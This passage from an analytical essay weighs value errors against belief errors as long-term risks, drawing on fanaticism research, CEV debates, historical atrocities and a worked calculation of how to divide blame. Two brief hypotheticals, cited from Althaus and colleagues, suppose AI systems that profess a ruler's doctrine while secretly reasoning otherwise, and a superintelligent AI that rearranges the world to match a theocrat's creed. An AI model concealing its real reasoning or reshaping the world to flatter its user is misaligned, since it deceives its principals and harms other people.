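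de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. The best translation from ten runs of the program was roughly this:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
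| Probability of old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end. After the translation, new square 5 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

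Other goals are less clear. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3. New square 4 now has a utility of 1 and new square 3 only 0.5, so the agent goes to new square 4, which is one step from the right end, as old square 3 was. But old square 3 was also two steps from the left end, and an agent that cared about that would go to new square 3. Learning the true length of the corridor does not show which distance mattered.

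de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. The paper also notes that people face ontological crises, and suggests finding out how they resolve them.

For instance, the people of a town might keep their river clean because they want, for its own sake, to please the spirit that lives in it. If they learn that there is no spirit, they have several options:

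- They can give up the value, and perhaps let the river fill with waste.
- They can care only about the feeling of having pleased a spirit, which a drug might provide more cheaply.
- They can look for the closest real thing, such as the fish, or the people downstream.
- They can build an artificial mind, put it in charge of the river, and try to please that.

All four are consistent with the facts. Two towns that began with the same value and gave up the same false belief could choose differently, and one might regret its choice after more reflection. Correcting a belief error can therefore make a value error possible. A civilisation that made such a choice in a hurry, and then built it into machines that never change their goals, might make that error permanent.

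### Truer beliefs in the service of bad aims

Accurate beliefs help an agent get what it wants, so they can make an agent with bad values more destructive. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) offers a framework for deciding whom to help and how. Benevolence is how well an actor's moral values fit the goal of a better long-term future. Intelligence includes true beliefs about the world and skill at planning and learning. Power covers other resources, such as money, political influence and physical force.

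They argue that making an actor more benevolent is almost always good. Making it more intelligent is good only if it is already benevolent enough, since otherwise it may carry out plans that are "well-guided towards bad goals". Giving it power is riskier still. A well-meaning actor with a harmful plan might notice the problem if it became more intelligent, but more power would only help it do the harm faster.

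MichaelA and JustinShovelain imagine a leader on an island where all that matters is that the group reaches a forest and avoids a pit of lava. Suppose each follower who reaches the forest counts as 1, and each who ends up in the lava counts as −1. The leader may want to reach the forest or the lava, and may have a good or a bad map.

| The leader wants to reach | Chance that the leader's path goes there | Expected value with 10 followers | Expected value with 100 followers |
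|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.9 | 8 | 80 |
| Forest | 0.3 | −4 | −40 |
| Lava | 0.9 | −8 | −80 |
| Lava | 0.3 | 4 | 40 |

A better map raises the result from −4 to 8 if the leader wants the forest, but lowers it from 4 to −8 if the leader wants the lava. More followers make good results better and bad results worse.

The table also contains an exception to the rule that benevolence helps. With the bad map, a leader who wants the lava takes most groups to the forest, and wanting the forest instead would lower the expected value from 4 to −4. The bad map is worse than no map, because a leader with no map would pick the right path half the time, giving an expected value of 0 whatever the leader wanted. Benevolence can therefore do harm when an actor's beliefs are consistently misleading, but not when the actor is simply ignorant. MichaelA and JustinShovelain say only that exceptions will be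 very rare.

How benevolent an actor must be before it is safe to teach them depends on what they would learn. MichaelA and JustinShovelain suggest that it may be safe to teach a merely self-interested dictatorship about the world's most important problems, but not about biotechnology. A selfish dictator who learns that an engineered virus would kill him too has a good reason not to release it, but proof that digital workers suffer would give him no selfish reason to treat them well. Truer beliefs among selfish people may therefore reduce the risk of extinction while doing little for those without power.

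False beliefs have sometimes limited the harm fanatics could do. Althaus and colleagues say that Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". The Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle.

This is not a dependable safeguard. Nazi Germany still built the V-2 rocket, and a fanatical regime can steal technology it could not have invented. Althaus and colleagues also suggest that a fanatical ruler's AI systems might profess his doctrine while secretly reasoning from the evidence to stay competitive. He could then keep all his false beliefs without harming his strategy.

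### Errors that cancel out

The leader who wants to reach the lava but has a bad map shows that two errors can be safer than one. The philosopher Richard Chappell calls such combinations "paired mistakes" and thinks they are common in ordinary moral thinking.

One of his pairs concerns outcomes that many people cause together. Suppose 10,000 households live around a lake, and each could draw extra water worth 3 to it. If too many do so, the lake's ecosystem will collapse permanently, at a loss of 100,000 to the community. Nobody knows how many households it would take, and every number from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely. Each household that draws the water therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the collapse. That is an expected loss of 10, which is more than the 3 the household would gain, so no household should draw the water.

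Maria thinks there is no chance that one household will make a difference. But she also thinks it is wrong to take part in a harm that a group does together, even if her own part changes nothing. Chappell regards this second view as a moral mistake, because he thinks only the difference she might make gives her a significant reason to hold back.

| Chance Maria assigns to tipping the lake | Does she think taking part is wrong in itself? | What she does |
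|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | Leaves the water |
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Leaves the water |
| 0 | Yes | Leaves the water |
| 0 | No | Draws the water |

Maria's two mistakes together lead her to do the right thing, which is to leave the water in the lake. She would still leave it there if someone corrected only her belief about the chance. But if someone corrected only her moral view, she would draw the water, and if all 10,000 households reasoned the same way, they would permanently destroy the lake.

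Many philosophers would deny that Maria's moral view is a mistake, since they think people share responsibility for what they do together. On their view, her only error is about the chance, and her sound values protect the lake from it. Changing her moral view alone is equally dangerous whether or not these philosophers are right.

In another of Chappell's pairs, some more powerful people greatly overestimate how often lying and force achieve good ends, but are held back by a belief that certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Chappell rejects both views. Suppose a general thinks a coup would make everyone better off, and refuses to lead one only because he swore an oath. If a philosopher convinces him that only results matter but doesn't change his judgement of coups, the general no longer has a reason to refuse.

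Chappell advises correcting both mistakes at once. He expects the true pair of beliefs to work better than the false pair, because accurate beliefs tend to be useful, but he suggests that people who cannot correct both mistakes may be better off keeping both.

One reader replied that half-corrections are rarely so dangerous, because people also reason backward from conclusions they are sure of. The general may be more certain that he should not lead a coup than he is of any theory. If he comes to believe that only results matter, he will conclude that coups must have bad results. This seems right about people with firm moral intuitions, but it is less reassuring about someone who badly wants power and would welcome an argument for taking it.

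Religious belief may also restrain people who want to create hell, as some respondents to the survey by Althaus and colleagues said they did. Most believers would consider any attempt to create it blasphemous, since Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. If there is no God, this restraint depends on a false belief, and a person who lost the faith but kept the wish would no longer be restrained by it.

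### Would the truth change a fanatic's mind?

Whether a fanatic would keep the wish after losing his faith matters for proposals to build AI that serves people's idealised preferences. In the version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would also work out what people would want if they were more like the people they wished to be. One might hope this would make even a fanatic's wishes harmless.

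Althaus and colleagues doubt that more knowledge would correct fanatics' values, because many fanatics reject the idea that knowing more should change what they believe. A man who thinks God has revealed the whole truth will see any revision as heresy. The person he wishes he were may be more devout and less willing to listen, so an AI that followed his idea of self-improvement could make him more extreme.

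They also argue that fanatics often want to be proved right more than they want to know the truth. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that some fanatics with advanced AI might keep their beliefs even once these were clearly wrong. They might regard giving them up as the greatest possible evil, and use the AI to make the world fit their beliefs.

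In another of their examples, the leader of a theocracy gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his happiness might spare him this by rearranging the world to match his creed.

Althaus and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that many people who are not fanatics also put other things above evidence. They report that about 20% of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence, but the underlying result is milder. On a scale of open-minded thinking, 19.2% scored below the midpoint, meaning their answers leaned, on average, towards disagreeing with statements such as the claim that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. About 30% of Americans say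 they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. More than half of respondents in Iran, and more than 90% in Pakistan, agreed that religion is always right in such a conflict.

These answers do not show that people value faith above truth. Someone who thinks that scripture comes from an all-knowing God and that scientists often make mistakes has a reason to trust scripture more than scientists. If she is wrong, her error is a false belief about which source is more reliable, and learning more could in principle correct it.

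The survey on eternal punishment bears more directly on what people want. Althaus and colleagues questioned 3,082 adults in six countries but kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions. More than half of them said at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7% or more. Wanting to create hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), though none of these correlations is strong.

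The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because paid online respondents do not represent their countries, may click through quickly, and may not mean what they say about abstract cases. Many contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, where only 13% of respondents met the conditions for inclusion, 51% agreed with creating hell. Only 25% both agreed and chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

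The survey is also limited because it measured what people want now, while the dispute is about what they would want if they knew more. But one result suggests that the wish for eternal punishment may not depend on belief in God. Most people in the United Kingdom and China are atheists or agnostics, yet the share of British people who consistently favoured eternal punishment was roughly similar to Pakistan's, and the Chinese share to Saudi Arabia's. The wish could still depend on other factual beliefs, such as the belief that the threat of hell would deter crime.

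The strongest reply to Althaus and colleagues is that fanatical creeds depend on factual claims. A zealot who wants heretics punished because God commands it, or because they are in league with the devil, would no longer have a reason to punish them if he learned that neither was true. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) argues that very few people with intact minds would choose to keep false beliefs that matter for the future, because people know how useful true beliefs are. Habryka adds that nobody with a badly broken mind can rise to power and stay there, and that much of the cruelty of dictators is a means of keeping power, so a dictator with nothing to fear would no longer need it.

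Some cruelty might remain, but Habryka expects it to be limited in scale. A man who hates Bob may want to torture him, but few people would want to create trillions of copies of him to torture. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a 2026 post, takes the opposite view, but one commenter on it guesses that only about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when under no pressure. The commenter also thinks that locking in one's current values would be strange.

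Other readers replied to Habryka that a zealot's wish for hell may no longer depend on his religious beliefs. He may at first want sinners to burn because God wills it, and later come to see their burning as part of a just world. Like the villagers' disgust at shellfish, this wish could survive the discovery that its original reason was false. Another reader described a man so obsessed with hurting Bob that he sees reflection as a threat, because a change of heart would relieve Bob's pain. He would reflect only in ways that preserved his hatred.

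More knowledge should remove wants that still depend on a false belief, but not wants that people now hold for their own sake. Nobody knows how many of a typical fanatic's wants are of each kind. Habryka has suggested a survey of whether people have a stable preference for false beliefs. A survey could also ask people who want eternal punishment whether they would still want it if there were no God and it deterred nobody, though people are poor at predicting how they would feel after losing a faith.

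The outcome also depends on who designs the process of reflection. If outsiders insist that it include all the evidence, it will probably remove the creed's false claims, but the fanatic may refuse to accept the result as what he really wants. If he designs it himself, he can leave out whatever might change his mind. Althaus and colleagues think some fanatics might agree to a neutral process if someone told them that more knowledge can only vindicate a true creed.

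A ruler may also never begin to reflect. One reader objected that Putin with total power would probably do something much less thoughtful than carry out his idealised preferences. Habryka largely accepts this. The argument assumes that the ruler has a well-aligned AI that keeps him from foolish mistakes, and Habryka expects that most of the ways someone like Putin might gain control of the future would not involve such an AI.

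## What past atrocities and reforms show

One way to compare the two errors is to estimate how many people died in past disasters because of wrong values and how many because of wrong beliefs. The answer depends heavily on which disasters one counts, and most of the largest involved both.

### Mass killings since 1800

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues analyse 116 events since 1800 in which deliberate mass killing left more than 100,000 people dead. The ten worst events account for 181 million of the 266 million total deaths, or 68%, so any explanation of the deaths overall depends mostly on how one explains those ten. They think ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them, including the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The eight also include the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war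 in nineteenth-century China. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold II's rule over the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

They define fanaticism as absolute certainty about both facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They judge fanaticism to be at least one of the few most important causes of the eight events.

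They also sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of government. Together, these events killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of the deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The remaining 39 million or so fall in neither group. Totalitarian governments accounted for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

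Many of these classifications are debatable, and Althaus and colleagues note that they are not historians. They split the Second World War into three events. If they had adjusted death tolls for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have been among the ten worst events, and the number of fanatical events would have fallen to seven. They think their main finding would hold despite such changes.

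The death tolls are also uncertain. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) gives 60 to 150 million deaths from mass killing in the past century. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives 80 to 200 million since 1900.

A deeper problem is that willingness to use extreme violence is one of the three criteria for fanaticism, so anyone who organises mass killings already meets it. The finding still has some content, because Leopold killed millions without qualifying as a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues also argue that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held fanatical views years before they took power. But people can stretch the label. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the EA Forum, a reader cited the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million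 people with Western encouragement, as evidence that a confident liberal worldview can be dangerous too. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killings, and that liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles by supporting them. Another reader noted that communists can say the same about Stalin.

### Fanaticism is not the same as wrong values

The 69% figure covers deaths attributed to fanaticism, which is defined partly by certainty about facts, so it does not measure deaths from wrong values alone. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who shares other Nazis' hatred but revises his beliefs in response to evidence. They consider him less dangerous because he could change his mind.

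Many killers also hold false beliefs about a threat. Leader Maynard connects mass killing with "radicalized security politics", in which perpetrators see killing as defence against dangerous enemies. When the danger is imaginary, the killing is based partly on a false belief.

Yet some of these beliefs were hardly honest mistakes. During the Great Purge of the 1930s, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to treason they had not committed. The officials had good reason to doubt evidence that they had to get through torture.

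The deaths not caused by fanaticism weren't caused by wrong beliefs either. Leopold's agents cut off workers' hands as a punishment, and better information about the Congo would not obviously have stopped him. His greed was a value error, though he was not a fanatic. One reader of the essay similarly argued that the Mongols just wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil. The dataset starts in 1800, so it excludes the Mongol conquests and most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Including all of these would lower the share of deaths due to fanaticism, but not the share due to wrong values.

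A historian who wanted to separate wrong values from wrong beliefs would have to ask, for each event, whether the killers would have stopped if they had known the facts. Nobody has done this for the 116 events, and for most of them the answer would be a guess.

### Deaths that nobody intended

Althaus and colleagues leave out famines and epidemics that they consider accidental. They exclude the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, because colonial rule and free-market ideology made droughts worse but starvation was not the goal. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, they count deaths from hunger and disease as well as violence. They explain that nineteenth-century records rarely separate violent deaths from those caused by hunger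 and disease, and that the killers often created the conditions in which people starved.

Other counts use different rules. The American political scientist Rudolph Rummel coined the term "democide" for killing by governments and, according to the encyclopedia article *Democide*, included deaths from criminal neglect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Encyclopedia of evil* describes a ranking by the librarian Matthew White that puts the Indian famines among the five deadliest human-caused catastrophes in history. The genocide scholar Benedict Kiernan criticized White's totals, telling the Taipei Times (2011) that averaging guesses with more precise counts can be misleading.

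The exclusion makes sense for Althaus and colleagues' purpose. They want to know what people want for its own sake, because they expect accidental harm to shrink as technology improves, and an accidental famine is little evidence of those wants. But a dataset of deliberate killings cannot show that deliberate killing is the greater danger, since belief errors do much of their damage through accidents.

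### The Great Leap Forward

The largest famine they exclude followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign, launched in 1958, to turn China into an industrial communist society. They attribute about 30 million deaths to the famine, well above the average of 18 million for their ten worst atrocities. They regard these deaths as unintended results of "delusional agricultural theories".

Several of the beliefs behind the campaign were false. A course website at Bowdoin College says the government adopted the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory that seeds of the same species do not compete with each other, and forced farmers to plant accordingly, which lowered yields. Mao also believed in very deep ploughing, which wasted labour without producing more grain. EBSCO's *Famine Decimates China* adds that a drive to protect the grain by killing sparrows led to more pests.

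False harvest reports then made the shortage much worse. Officials at each level inflated the figures they passed upwards. In one year, according to EBSCO, the government reported 375 million tons of grain when farmers had produced only about 200 million. The state based its demands for grain on such reports. If it had demanded 30% of the reported harvest, for example, it would have taken 112.5 million tons, or about 56% of the actual harvest.

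The false figures behind this apparent belief error arose partly because the leaders punished people who told them the truth. The encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* describes local officials who feared political persecution and competed to meet quotas based on Mao's exaggerated claims. They collected "surpluses" that did not exist and left farmers to starve. Higher officials did not dare to report the disaster, and national leaders blamed the weather and did little. A more recent version of *Great Leap Forward* says that misreporting grew worse after a party conference at Lushan in 1959, when the leadership stepped up its campaigns against "rightists".

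Other decisions are harder to explain by ignorance. China kept exporting grain during the famine. The economic history *What was the Great Leap Forward?* explains that Mao did not want to admit there was a famine and thought exports would help him save face. Someone who exports food to hide a famine has at least some idea that people are hungry, and gives their lives too little weight.

Officials also used violence. TheCollector's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward & How It Killed Millions* attributes 6 to 8% of the deaths to torture. Even if the famine killed only 15 million people, 6% would be 900,000 torture deaths, enough on their own to rank among the larger events in the dataset.

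Nobody knows how many people died in the Great Leap Forward. Researchers' estimates of "excess deaths", meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, range from about 15 million to 55 million. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, which is sceptical of the higher figures, cites a figure of 16.5 million from official Chinese sources.

Including the Great Leap Forward famine raises the share of deaths due to fanatical actors if the famine is classified as fanaticism, and lowers it if the famine is classified as a policy failure. Its victims could be counted as victims of fanaticism because Althaus and colleagues call the campaign "ideologically-driven" elsewhere in their essay. The table uses 30 million deaths for the Great Leap Forward and 27 million for the Indian famines, which it treats as non-fanatical.

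| Deaths counted | Fanatical share if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical | Fanatical share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures (253 million) | 69% | 69% |
| With the Great Leap Forward (283 million) | 72% | 61% |
| With the Great Leap Forward and the Indian famines (310 million) | 66% | 56% |

Fanatical actors are still responsible for most of the deaths in every case. The famines matter more for comparing values with beliefs. The original figures include no accidental famines, but the 57 million deaths from these two sources would make up 18% of the new total.

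It would still be wrong to attribute all 57 million deaths to wrong beliefs, because when a disaster requires both wrong beliefs and wrong values, there is no correct way to divide the deaths between them. Suppose the Chinese famine required both false harvest figures and leaders who cared too little about the peasants. Correcting either error would then have saved all 30 million people, so each error caused all 30 million deaths, and adding the two totals would count every death twice.

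### The witch trials

Moral philosophers often use the European witch trials as an example of killing based on a false factual belief. The people who burned witches thought their neighbours had made pacts with the devil and were using magic to harm others. On this view, people stopped killing witches because they stopped believing in them, and did not need better values to stop.

A Macmillan history textbook says that courts tried 100,000 to 200,000 people for witchcraft in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and executed 40,000 to 60,000. Of those tried and executed, 75 to 85% were women. Some theorists of the time believed that witches belonged to an international conspiracy to overthrow Christianity, much as later fanatics believed in conspiracies of Jews or class enemies.

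Witch trials could hardly have happened without a belief in witches, but that belief does not explain where they happened. People in Spain, Portugal and Italy also believed in witches, yet Voltmer's *Witch Hunts* finds that hunts were largely prevented where the Inquisition kept control of the trials. In Portugal, the Inquisition ordered perhaps ten executions. Between 1610 and 1614, the inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías ended the hunts in the Spanish Basque country, after secular judges had executed many people on the French side of the border.

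One difference was that these inquisitors did not accept a confessed witch's accusation against a supposed accomplice as evidence. If a court did accept such accusations, and each trial led to two more, one trial would lead to 1,024 trials in the tenth round. If each trial led to half a trial on average, the whole chain would come to about two trials. Courts that shared a false belief about witches could therefore kill very different numbers of people, depending on how carefully they checked whether a particular person was one.

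Self-interest may also have contributed to witch trials. In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) studied data on more than 43,000 people tried in 21 European countries and more than 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. They found more trials where the two churches competed more intensely for followers, and they argue that each church used the trials to attract believers. If so, some of those responsible had a motive to hold trials whether or not they believed the charges.

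Competition probably isn't the whole explanation, since the Macmillan textbook says that witch trials became less common in the early decades of the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants were busy fighting each other. *How Churches Used Witch Hunts to Gain More Followers* mentions other theories that blame bad weather, falling incomes and weak government.

The witch trials therefore resulted less purely from false beliefs than philosophers tend to suppose. A better understanding of nature would have prevented them, but so might stricter courts or churches that cared less about winning converts. The trials were also much smaller than the atrocities in the dataset, since even the high estimate of 60,000 executions over two centuries is below its threshold of 100,000 for a single event.

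### The abolition of slavery

Reforms show what it took to stop a great wrong. One of the most closely studied is the British campaign that led Parliament to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Historians disagree about whether values, beliefs or interests changed.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams made the classic argument that interests led Britain to abolish slavery. He argued that Britain gave it up because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas spread after American independence. MacAskill rejects this explanation in *What We Owe the Future*, relying mostly on Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977). In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), Wyman-McCarthy agrees that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits. But he says the claim about free-market ideas lasted longer,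 and historians kept asking because of it how far changes across society, and not just activists, brought about abolition.

MacAskill thinks that moral attitudes mattered most in the abolition of slavery and that their change was not inevitable. He credits thinkers, writers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and enslaved rebels. One of his heroes is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the early eighteenth century and spent years shocking other Quakers with public protests against it. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes MacAskill's cautious wording, that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

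His main historical source is Christopher Leslie Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006), but Brown's account fits a change of values less well. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says it took no great moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing was wrong. Many eighteenth-century Britons were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing. Brown compares them to people today who think killing animals for food is cruel but still eat meat.

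The American Revolution changed this by making slavery a useful political issue. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. After the war, opposing the slave trade also served the separate aims of various people and groups. It helped Quakers strengthen their identity, and it helped the young campaigner Thomas Clarkson make a name for himself. Brown does not think this made them insincere. He knows of only one abolitionist, Anthony Benezet, for whom no other purpose mattered as much as opposing slavery.

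If Brown is right, most Britons correctly preferred a world without slavery, other things being equal, before the campaign began. One could say that they made a value error by giving the suffering of enslaved people too little weight compared with cheap sugar. One could also call it a failure of will, since many did less than their own judgement required.

Beliefs changed as well. According to Wyman-McCarthy, most Britons who thought about the slave trade in the eighteenth century considered it a part of the world that could not be changed. This false belief about what people could achieve gave anyone who disliked the trade a reason not to act. Brown writes that defenders of slavery had long claimed that enslaved people were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives, but that by the middle of the century critics were treating this story as a convenient fiction.

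The abolitionists also held a false belief, that slavery would decline steadily once the slave trade ended. When it did not, they tried registering enslaved people to detect smuggling, then asked owners to treat enslaved people less harshly, then called for gradual emancipation and finally for immediate emancipation. The law abolishing slavery came 26 years after the law abolishing the trade. The abolitionists' good values did not prevent the mistake, but gave them a reason to notice that their plan was failing and try another.

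Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2* objects that MacAskill says little about revolution, war and paying off slaveowners. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and slavery in the United States ended after a civil war. Slaveowners who lost a war or accepted payment did not have to change their values. A society can therefore sometimes end the effects of wrong values while many of its members still hold them.

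Brown thinks no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, though Haiti is an obvious problem for that claim. He also thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. If so, a cruel institution could have survived industrialisation and better science, which supports the view that better knowledge does not correct values by itself. But Brown is judging what would have happened in one case, and he himself calls counterfactuals "tricky things".

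### Disasters that people survived

None of these outcomes was permanent for civilisation, although the deaths could not be undone. Nazi Germany lost the war, the Soviet Union collapsed, the Chinese famine ended within a few years, courts stopped trying witches, and slavery is now illegal everywhere. Death tolls are therefore a poor guide to which errors last. Althaus and colleagues point out that North Korea's government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, while keeping most of its 26 million people in misery. If such a government ruled the world forever, it could destroy most of the future's value and still rank low among atrocities by death toll.

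How long errors lasted is more relevant. Within a few years, China abandoned the policies that caused its famine, while slavery lasted for thousands of years. This fits the idea that people correct false beliefs faster than bad values. But the belief in witches also survived for centuries, because executing an innocent woman did not reveal that she was innocent.

Historians also judge causes after they know the results, which makes it easy to see that Nazism would lead to mass murder. Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to a billion people today hold views they would classify as fanatical, but almost none of these people will ever kill anyone. A fair test would compare fanatical movements that committed atrocities with similar ones that did not, and would classify both before anyone knew which movements would commit them.

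The historical record also excludes the worst possible cases, because a disaster that killed everyone, whether by mistake or on purpose, would leave no one to record it.

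## How the choice of frame changes the risk analysis and the remedies

The worst mistakes have never happened, so people who study them have to decide in advance what to look for. The name they give the danger can affect which cases they include, which error they blame and what they try to fix.

### The name "moral error"

A commenter on MacAskill's 2025 essay about moral error objected to the term. The commenter was probably Gooen, since the comment links to its writer's own work on epistemic lock-in. Many of MacAskill's examples involve false beliefs, the commenter pointed out, and calling them all "moral errors" assumes that differences in values matter more than differences in how people form beliefs. The name itself could lock in that doubtful assumption. The commenter also suspected that people in effective altruism have more academic training in morality than in epistemics, the study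 of how to form accurate beliefs, so it seemed "a bit convenient" for specialists in morality to present moral lock-in as a major risk.

The suspicion about training applies to both sides. Gooen researches forecasting and epistemics at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and might find it just as convenient to conclude that beliefs are the bigger problem. A person's training may explain why they noticed a danger, but we can't tell from it whether the danger is real.

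MacAskill's essay offers a partial reply. He allows for mistakes of fact, but emphasises values because people with almost any aim benefit from accurate beliefs. People who worry about moral error also pay attention to epistemics. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* describes good epistemics as extremely valuable and predicts that human-level AI will affect them greatly.

The objection to the name still has some merit. A society that never settles other stars because it gets the physics wrong fits MacAskill's definition of moral error poorly. His other term, "mistopia", avoids this problem because it describes how much value a society has lost, whatever the cause. People can therefore agree that a future would be a mistopia and then argue about why.

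They would still disagree about causes. Gooen considers epistemic lock-in the bigger problem mainly because beliefs seem to change values more than the reverse. If that is right, many value errors begin as belief errors, and someone who studies only the values will notice the problem late.

### One scenario under two headings

Suppose a future society denies its digital workers any moral status, and billions of them live badly as a result. MacAskill's essay lists this among its moral questions. Another reader suggested sorting such cases by where the decision-makers go wrong. They may have the right moral views but misjudge the facts or reason badly, or they may have the wrong views about who counts, how well a life is going, or how to combine many lives into a total.

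The legislators may believe, correctly, that anything able to suffer counts, and deny the workers moral status only because they think the workers feel nothing. Their law would still look like a mistake about who counts, because a law based on that mistake would have the same text.

A law can also depend on both wrong beliefs and wrong values even if no legislator has both. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote to deny the workers moral status. Of these, 35 think the workers feel nothing, and 25 know that they suffer but do not care. Either proving to the 35 that the workers suffer or persuading the 25 to care would change enough votes to defeat the law. Historians could therefore truthfully attribute the law to either ignorance or callousness.

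Some questions are hard to classify as being about values or about beliefs. MacAskill asks how a being's capacity for wellbeing depends on the size of its brain. The answer determines whether one mind with 100 billion processing units is better than a million minds with 100,000 each. If capacity rises in proportion to size, the two options are equally good. If it rises with the square of size, the single large mind is a million times better. If it rises with the logarithm, the small minds are together about 450,000 times better. Perhaps science could discover which rule is true, but people might agree about every measurable feature of these minds and still disagree about how much each life is worth.

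Whether a mistake is blamed on wrong values or wrong beliefs may decide whether people campaign for rights or pay for research on consciousness. In the vote example, either could succeed, so the sensible choice depends on which group of legislators would be easier to persuade.

### Dividing the blame

A calculation shows why nobody can say exactly what share of a risk comes from value errors and what share from belief errors. Suppose a civilisation has a 0.3 chance of making a serious value error and, independently, a 0.4 chance of making a serious belief error.

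| Errors made | Chance of this case | Chance of permanent loss in this case | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| Value error alone | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| Belief error alone | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.254 |

If the civilisation could rule out value errors, the remaining risk would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, a reduction of 0.174. If it could rule out belief errors instead, the remaining risk would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, a reduction of 0.104. The two reductions add up to 0.278, which is 0.024 more than the whole risk, because both include the extra risk that arises when the errors occur together. In that case the chance of loss is 0.9, which is 0.2 more than the sum of the separate chances (0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7). Both errors occur in 12% of cases, so the amount counted twice is 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024.

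The value error's share of the blame therefore depends on which error we imagine removing first. It is 69% if we remove the value error first and 59% if we remove it second. Economists sometimes average over the possible orders, which gives 64% here. This average, called the Shapley value, is a fair convention for dividing a total, but it does not establish how much each error contributed causally.

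Value errors are present in 78% of the losses and belief errors in 65%, so a writer using a looser way of counting could report either that most losses involve wrong values or that most involve wrong beliefs.

If the errors tend to offset each other, as when a leader wants the wrong thing but a bad map gets in the way, the reductions in risk from fixing each error alone add up to less than the total risk. Suppose the chance of loss when both errors are present is only 0.4. The total risk is then 0.194, while the separate reductions are 0.114 and 0.044.

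The example also assumes that neither error causes the other, which Gooen denies. Suppose a civilisation with a belief error has a 0.6 chance of also making a value error, and one without a belief error has a 0.1 chance. The overall chances are still 0.4 for a belief error and 0.3 for a value error, but the total risk is now 0.278. Removing value errors lowers that risk by 0.198. Removing belief errors lowers it by 0.228, because it also prevents two-thirds of the value errors. Belief errors are now the better target, although they are no more common than before and no more harmful by themselves. If value errors caused belief errors instead, for example through motivated reasoning, value errors would be the better target by a wider margin than in the original example.

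Even a correct ranking of the errors would not tell us which remedy is best, because no remedy removes an error completely and some are much cheaper than others. In the original example, suppose a foundation could spend the same sum either on moral education that would prevent 10% of value errors or on forecasting that would prevent 30% of belief errors. Moral education would lower the total risk by about 0.017 and forecasting by about 0.031. Forecasting is the better choice as long as the share of belief errors it prevents is more than 1.7 times the share of value errors that moral education prevents.

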